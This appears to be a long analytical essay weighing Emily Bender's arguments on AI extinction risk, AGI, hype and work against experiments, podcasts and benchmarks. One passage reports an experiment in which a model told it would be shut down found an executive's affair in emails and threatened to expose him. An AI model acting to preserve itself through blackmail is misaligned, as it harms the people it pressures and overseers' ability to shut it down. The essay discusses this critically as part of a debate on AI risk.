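Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite Bender and Hanna's article as a source of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophe. Other groups read five about present harms such as bias or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The June study asked about all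 three.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

One result did favour Bender. In the May study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the larger June study found no such effect.

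Bender's best answer is that the experiments tested the wrong people. The complaint printed in Scientific American was about "regulatory attention", and a legislature can hold only so many hearings, while someone filling in a survey can worry about everything at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but considers the questions of funding, expertise and institutional agendas still open.

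The evidence on whether warnings about extinction have dominated AI policy is mixed. Hanna told KQED that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had asked participants for their "probability of doom" at one of his nine AI forums in 2023, but one forum doesn't show that the subject dominated the series. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, however, concentrated on extreme dangers. None of this shows what regulators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

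Apart from Bender's arguments, campaigners have a practical reason not to focus on extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of political messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

### Senator Sanders and the text-extruding machines

Bender applies these ideas most clearly in Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), recorded that May. The week before, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing politician best known for defending workers, had held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". The hosts and Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, played clips from the panel and responded to them.

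Sanders first discussed what would happen "if" AI became smarter than people, but soon described the companies as building "a runaway train with no brakes". Bender objected that he had jumped from a frightening possibility to something already under way. Her criticism of his wording is fair, although people normally take precautions before they are certain of needing them.

Panellist David Krueger, an AI researcher, then said the worry was about agents rather than chatbots. Bender described agents as "synthetic text extruding machines that you hooked up to other software", so that "random actions" happen in the world.

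Most of that is accurate. In an agent, a language model writes text that other software treats as a command, for instance to run a program or send an email. The software returns the result as text, the model continues from there, and the cycle repeats. But the word "random" is wrong. Chance plays a part in which words the model picks, but agents now often finish a day's worth of programming, which they could not do if they acted at random.

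More importantly, the description doesn't show that agents are safe. The argument for losing control requires only a system that acts effectively towards some end, not one that understands or is conscious. Bender came close to this point herself a few minutes earlier. Tegmark had argued that humans keep other animals in zoos because humans are smarter, and she answered that plenty of viruses and bacteria "can take us out". Her reply is a good objection to the idea that intelligence determines who dominates whom, but it also shows that something with no understanding can kill a great many people.

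Tegmark's main evidence was an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found emails showing that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Bender replied that Anthropic had done "some interactive fiction with Claude" and got a sequence of tokens that matched the story. She is right that the company in the experiment and its emails were invented, which Tegmark should have made clearer, and that the result doesn't prove the model had a desire to survive. But if the same model had the same role in a real company, the same tokens would send a real threat to the executive, whether or not Claude was writing fiction.

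The episode is stronger on responsibility. Hanna argued that what an agent can do depends on the control that people have ceded to it, and that Krueger's emphasis on autonomy excuses the people who connect agents to critical systems. Maréchal added that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. This suggests regulating what people may connect these systems to, a practical remedy that someone who fears losing control could also support. Human responsibility and loss of control are compatible, since a company can be fully responsible for releasing a system it cannot recall.

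The hosts were also right to distrust one of the scores that people cite as evidence of progress. On SWE-bench, a test of programming, the best result had risen from 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent, and Bender suggested that the problems might have been in the training data. Some were, and according to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI had said in February 2026 that this was partly why a widely used version of the test was no longer informative. Krueger said he didn't know whether the companies would succeed in building superintelligence, but he guessed it would take about five years and would be surprised if it took twenty. Bender said it was "never gonna happen", which is a stronger prediction than doubts about a programming test can support.

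Sanders does seem to have trusted AI too much. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* reports that his staff published a warning that AI could replace 97 million jobs, and that the figure came from asking ChatGPT.

### What regulators should do

Bender repeated her position twice in the autumn of 2026. In the September newsletter, a reading list for anxious readers, she and her colleagues describe doomers as a subculture that believes it is building "a machine god", and say that policymakers who listen to doomers are falling for Big Tech's narrative. They quote this argument unchanged from chapter 6.

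On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender gave an interview for KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She was concerned that the new money could steer officials towards hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to attend to harms to workers, the environment, education and healthcare. She also wanted policy debates to centre on people who live near data centres or whose bosses have decided that a machine can do their job.

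Those people should be heard whatever one thinks about extinction, but that doesn't mean regulators must ignore everyone else. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the House of Lords' more moderate view, which was that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and policymakers should concentrate on nearer problems. A committee added, however, that it could not rule out catastrophe.

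The choice may also be less stark than Bender makes it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI can worsen other existential risks through its effects on politics and society. The pause letter also cited their paper, and Dori-Hacohen objected, as Bender did, telling Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen such risks. The outside audits and liability for damage that the letter proposed would help against either kind of harm.

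American politics that month partly supported both Bender and her critics. In the show notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), Bender and Hanna write that voters widely rejected new data centres in the November elections, which suggests that years of talk about extinction had not distracted those voters. Bender and Hanna also complain that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups.

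## What does Bender say about AGI, and has her position hardened?

Bender is confident that nobody will build superintelligence, partly because she holds that "artificial intelligence" has never named one kind of technology, which leaves AGI as a goal that nobody has defined. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that when companies say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

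Bender (2026) makes the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the same month. She traces the term to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Their plans covered programming languages, artificial neurons and machines that would improve themselves. On her account, they needed a label that would group these projects together for a funder and distinguish them from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field. They also offered the "conjecture" that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender writes that calling this a conjecture spared them from defending it or defining their terms.

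Companies now apply the label "AI" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, match photographs of faces or generate text. Bender thinks the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when the systems are separate and "all purpose-built". That is true of a program that predicts protein shapes, but it describes a language model poorly, since people use the same model to translate, write software and prove theorems.

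### Three meanings of "generalization"

Bender distinguishes three meanings of "generalization" in machine learning research. The first is how well a system works on data that its developers did not use to build it. Developers test this by holding some data back, because a spam filter that has only memorised old emails will fail on new ones. The second is the use of one type of algorithm for many jobs. The same neural network design can learn from X-rays or from photographs of birds, though each trained system does only its own job. The third, which some researchers hope for, is a "general learning algorithm" that could learn as flexibly as people do. This is close to what most of them mean by AGI.

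Bender objects only to the search for a general learning algorithm, which she blames for bad science and harm to society. Researchers have no direct measure of flexible learning, so they use substitutes. They treated the size of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the variety of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, as signs of generality. They then claimed progress on "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding" that the results didn't support.

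This is a good objection to those claims, but current language models do not clearly fit any of the three meanings. They do not learn as flexibly as a person, yet they are not specialised for one job either. Researchers can also test their breadth in the ordinary way, with held-out data or open problems in mathematics.

Bender also rejects attempts to define AI by comparison with people. Such definitions leave it unclear whether a system counts if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can do. She also considers human intelligence itself an ill-defined idea with roots in race science. That is a reason to distrust any single scale of intelligence, but forecasters may not need such a scale.

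### The "AI 2027" episode

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up research on the next. By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. Readers can then choose an ending in which the race continues or one in which it slows down.

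Bender and Hanna (2025) spent about an hour on the scenario in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast. Bender promised to explain why AGI is "not inevitable nor possibly even real". Some of their objections are good. In the scenario, AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, and Bender complained that the authors seemed to have forgotten testing and algorithm design. Hanna, who studies protest, pointed out that the scenario's 10,000-person march against AI would be small for Washington. A listener noticed that the word "union" never appears. Bender could see none of Donald Trump's "chaos" in the fictional president, who calmly defers to his advisers.

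These points make the story less believable, but they don't address its central mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research. A footnote in the scenario is more relevant to Bender's own view. According to it, anyone who doubts that AI understands things can read "behaves as if it understands" instead, and the story comes out the same. Bender called this an "end run" around the fact that the systems only extrude text. She said that believing the output and knowing that it is synthetic are "two very different things". That is true for a reader, but if a program finds a way to train its successor in half the time, the training takes half the time regardless of what anyone believes about the program.

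Forecasters can answer the complaint that AGI is undefined in much the same way, by choosing milestones that are tasks. One of the scenario's milestones is a system that can completely automate AI research and development. A laboratory would have reached the most important part of that milestone if it could make progress just as fast without its best AI researchers, and nobody would need to define intelligence to judge this. The scenario also includes a prediction that anyone could check, that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025.

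Defining milestones by tasks doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Leaked problems later helped make SWE-bench unreliable, which is the sort of failure Bender warns about. The scenario also defines superintelligence as beating the best humans "at everything that doesn't require a body", which raises her question again of what counts as something people can do. Her argument works against sweeping terms like this but has little force against the narrower milestones.

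It also fits badly with her prediction that nobody will ever build superintelligence. If a goal has no definition, nobody can predict that people will fail to reach it.

### Ridicule as a method

Hanna said on the episode that she did not want to debate premises she found absurd, and Bender agreed, saying "we're gonna ridicule them". The podcast had begun with the same aim. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe an April 2022 group chat with Gebru and Mitchell about how to answer hype that was too long to take apart on Twitter. Mitchell suggested imitating *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over terrible science fiction films.

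A few months later, Bender came across "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that takes about an hour to read. She and Hanna went through it live on Twitch, expecting to finish in one session, but they needed three. They recorded the second in September 2022. The streams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which reached its 85th episode in September 2026.

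404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* presents mockery as a way to keep technology companies' claims in check. Mockery can stop a confident tone from passing for evidence, and the hosts find weak sources by reading footnotes. The "AI 2027" episode shows the drawback. Bender had searched for the footnote about understanding to discuss it, but she dismissed it in a few sentences, even though it contains one of the best replies to her position. She doesn't always avoid debate, however. The show notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) link to one she had with the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck.

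### *The AI Con* on public services and work

The book came out in May 2025. Bender and Hanna suggest talking about "automation" instead of AI and asking what exactly a system automates. They distinguish systems that make decisions about people, classify things, recommend things, convert information from one format to another, and generate text or images.

Many of Bender and Hanna's examples come from public services. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had matched his driving licence photo to a video of someone else stealing. That August, British students who could not sit their A-level exams received grades from an algorithm that used earlier results at their schools, until protests forced officials to withdraw them. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from their book,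 Bender and Hanna find that such cases follow a pattern in which people trust an oversold system and someone is harmed as a result.

Neither example involves a language model, so the book groups together technologies that its authors say have little in common. They use "AI" for whatever companies sell under that name, and they ask readers to imagine quotation marks around it. That usage is fair when discussing how companies sell these products, but a mistaken face match in Detroit is not evidence about what a chatbot can do.

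Bender and Hanna argue that AI threatens stable careers and replaces them with gig work, and that the resulting services are poor imitations. The jacket of their book's British edition gives their answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs as "LOL". *Media*, on Bender's university website, lists among her op-eds a December 2025 article with Hanna for WIRED, whose Japanese title means that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion.

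*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test the claim that the machines can't do the work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent, which fit Bender and Hanna's account well. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half the projects, but a machine that only imitated work would not equal a professional on two projects in five.

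The index does not settle the rest of Bender and Hanna's argument. It covers freelance projects, which are self-contained and can be delivered over the internet, unlike most of what a nurse or a teacher does. It also does not measure what happens to freelancers' pay, who keeps the savings, or whether the work was worth doing. Better agents could even speed up the loss of stable careers that they predict, because employers would have a stronger reason to use such agents.

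They also misjudged the timing. They wrote in late 2024, at what felt like "the height of the AI hype bubble". The following August, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) collected headlines about a coming crash and suggested that sentiment might be turning. Fifteen months later, Anthropic floated on the stock market. A crash may still come, but falling prices would not show that the technology doesn't work.

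### Two criticisms of the book

Reviewers who use the technology have complained that the book leaves out its benefits. In LLRX's *Book Review*, a lawyer and former schoolteacher credits Bender and Hanna with insights, such as that automation may deprive young workers of mentors, but finds their "relentless negativity" grating. The reviewer prefers *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also attack exaggerated claims but accept that generative AI is already useful. The reviewer also describes an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told Bender and Hanna that ChatGPT had helped him plan a short visit to Paris. They advised Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to look at French newspapers and ask people there for tips.

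Bender and Hanna do accept some uses of AI. In the excerpt, they write that well-tested tools with a limited purpose "deserve their place", and they name spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need attention. So the reviewer is wrong to attribute to them the claim that AI is "always worthless". But the reviewer's complaint was mainly about generative AI, and these examples do little to rebut it. In 2023, Bender told a hospital audience that there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for large language models.

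In a deeper criticism from the left, *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, and argue that the worst uses of AI don't depend on such promises. They cite the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. If the aim is to frighten people into silence, the AI's mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

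Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. They agree with Bender and Hanna that talk of replacing workers is advertising, but point out that the customers are employers and investors, while workers hear a threat. To push wages down, an employer needs only a cheap substitute that is good enough, just as fast fashion took over much of the clothing market without matching the quality of the clothes it displaced.

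Bender and Hanna could reply that exposing false claims weakens the threat, since a union can bargain harder if everyone knows the machine can't do the job. They also write about displaced workers at length, and Blix and Glimmer acknowledge that most critics of hype understand the politics. But the reply works only where the machine can't do the job. As scores on the Remote Labor Index rise, the reply applies in fewer cases, while Blix and Glimmer's argument is unaffected.

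### What has changed since 2020

Bender's thesis about language models has hardly changed. She now criticizes more targets and her public tone is sharper, but the biggest change is in what she wants people to do.

The 2020 argument about form and meaning reappears in "Stochastic Parrots" a year later and in the 2023 hospital lecture *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, where Bender wrote that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" (Bender, 2023). *The AI Con* still includes "stochastic parrots" among her suggested names for them. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend "conversation simulator" for a chatbot and "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for an agent. Bender's thesis has changed less than the systems, and she now applies it to chatbots that no longer fit the 2020 paper's premise.

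Bender has clearly become more sceptical about AGI. "Stochastic Parrots" treated general language understanding as a reasonable long-term goal and doubted only the route to it. The encyclopedia article treats the pursuit of human-like learning, which is not quite the same goal, as a mistake in itself.

Bender first criticised people in her own field. In 2020 she criticised researchers who thought their models understood language, and in 2021 she criticised the race to build larger models. By 2023 she was responding to the pause letter, and by 2025 to the whole industry and its forecasters. Her range of targets has since grown. The newsletter archive of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 includes a December 2025 attack on Bernie Sanders, advice to refuse when a doctor asks to record an appointment, and an article on Seattle's use of AI for emergency calls.

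Bender's tone has become noticeably harsher, although the 2021 paper she wrote with colleagues was already pointed in likening other researchers' best work to a parrot. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked "whether enough thought has been put into the potential risks". In November 2025, after a self-driving car killed a cat in San Francisco, the newsletter ran the headline "Fuck Waymo, Long Live KitKat". Much of the difference comes from the change of medium, because the encyclopedia article is about as sober as the 2021 paper.

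Her remedies in 2021 were mostly conditions on research, and even the firmest, a "bright line" at imitating human behaviour, did not forbid the work. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted the "bright line" passage that March. *The AI Con* aims to help people make better decisions about "how and when to use automation", which assumes that they will sometimes use it.

In 2026 Bender turned to urging people to resist or refuse AI. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and scholarship. In a July episode, *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?*, Hanna and Bender (2026) discussed a UNESCO framework for teaching students about AI. Bender wanted institutions to "keep refusal on the table as an option" and said she loved a listener's suggestion that the only responsible use might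 be none. On 28 August, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter article, *Six problems with talking about the ethical or...*, as a guide to leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance".

In a thread earlier in the summer, Bender had described six habits of people on that middle ground. She said they get defensive and treat doubts about a product as indifference to the needs it is supposed to meet. She said they also bring up other people's flights and meat-eating when someone mentions data centres, complain that strong criticism puts people off, and cite scientific successes sold as "AI". Finally, they believe that they personally can use the technology with care, and Bender asks them, "How do you know?"

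Most of this concerns people's motives, which don't show whether they are right. Her final question is a good one for somebody who relies on a chatbot to summarise documents, but a mathematician whose proof has passed a computer check can answer it. She suggests that people who cite scientific successes stop calling unrelated technologies "AI", so that they needn't defend the others. That works for a biologist who predicts protein shapes with specialised software. It has worked less well for mathematics since that autumn, because the successes there came from language models themselves.

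Bender's tougher remedy arguably follows from her old one. Companies released convincing imitations of human conversation to the public without the understanding that "Stochastic Parrots" had called for, and a critic whose conditions go unmet may reasonably start to refuse. But refusal is riskier for some people than for others. AI Humanist's *Emily Bender*, an admiring piece, points out that she speaks with the security of a tenured professor, while most people have to do as their boss says. Refusal is more realistic when people do it together. In April 2026, according to Bender's newsletter, journalists at ProPublica walked out for 24 hours after managers would not rule out layoffs related to AI.
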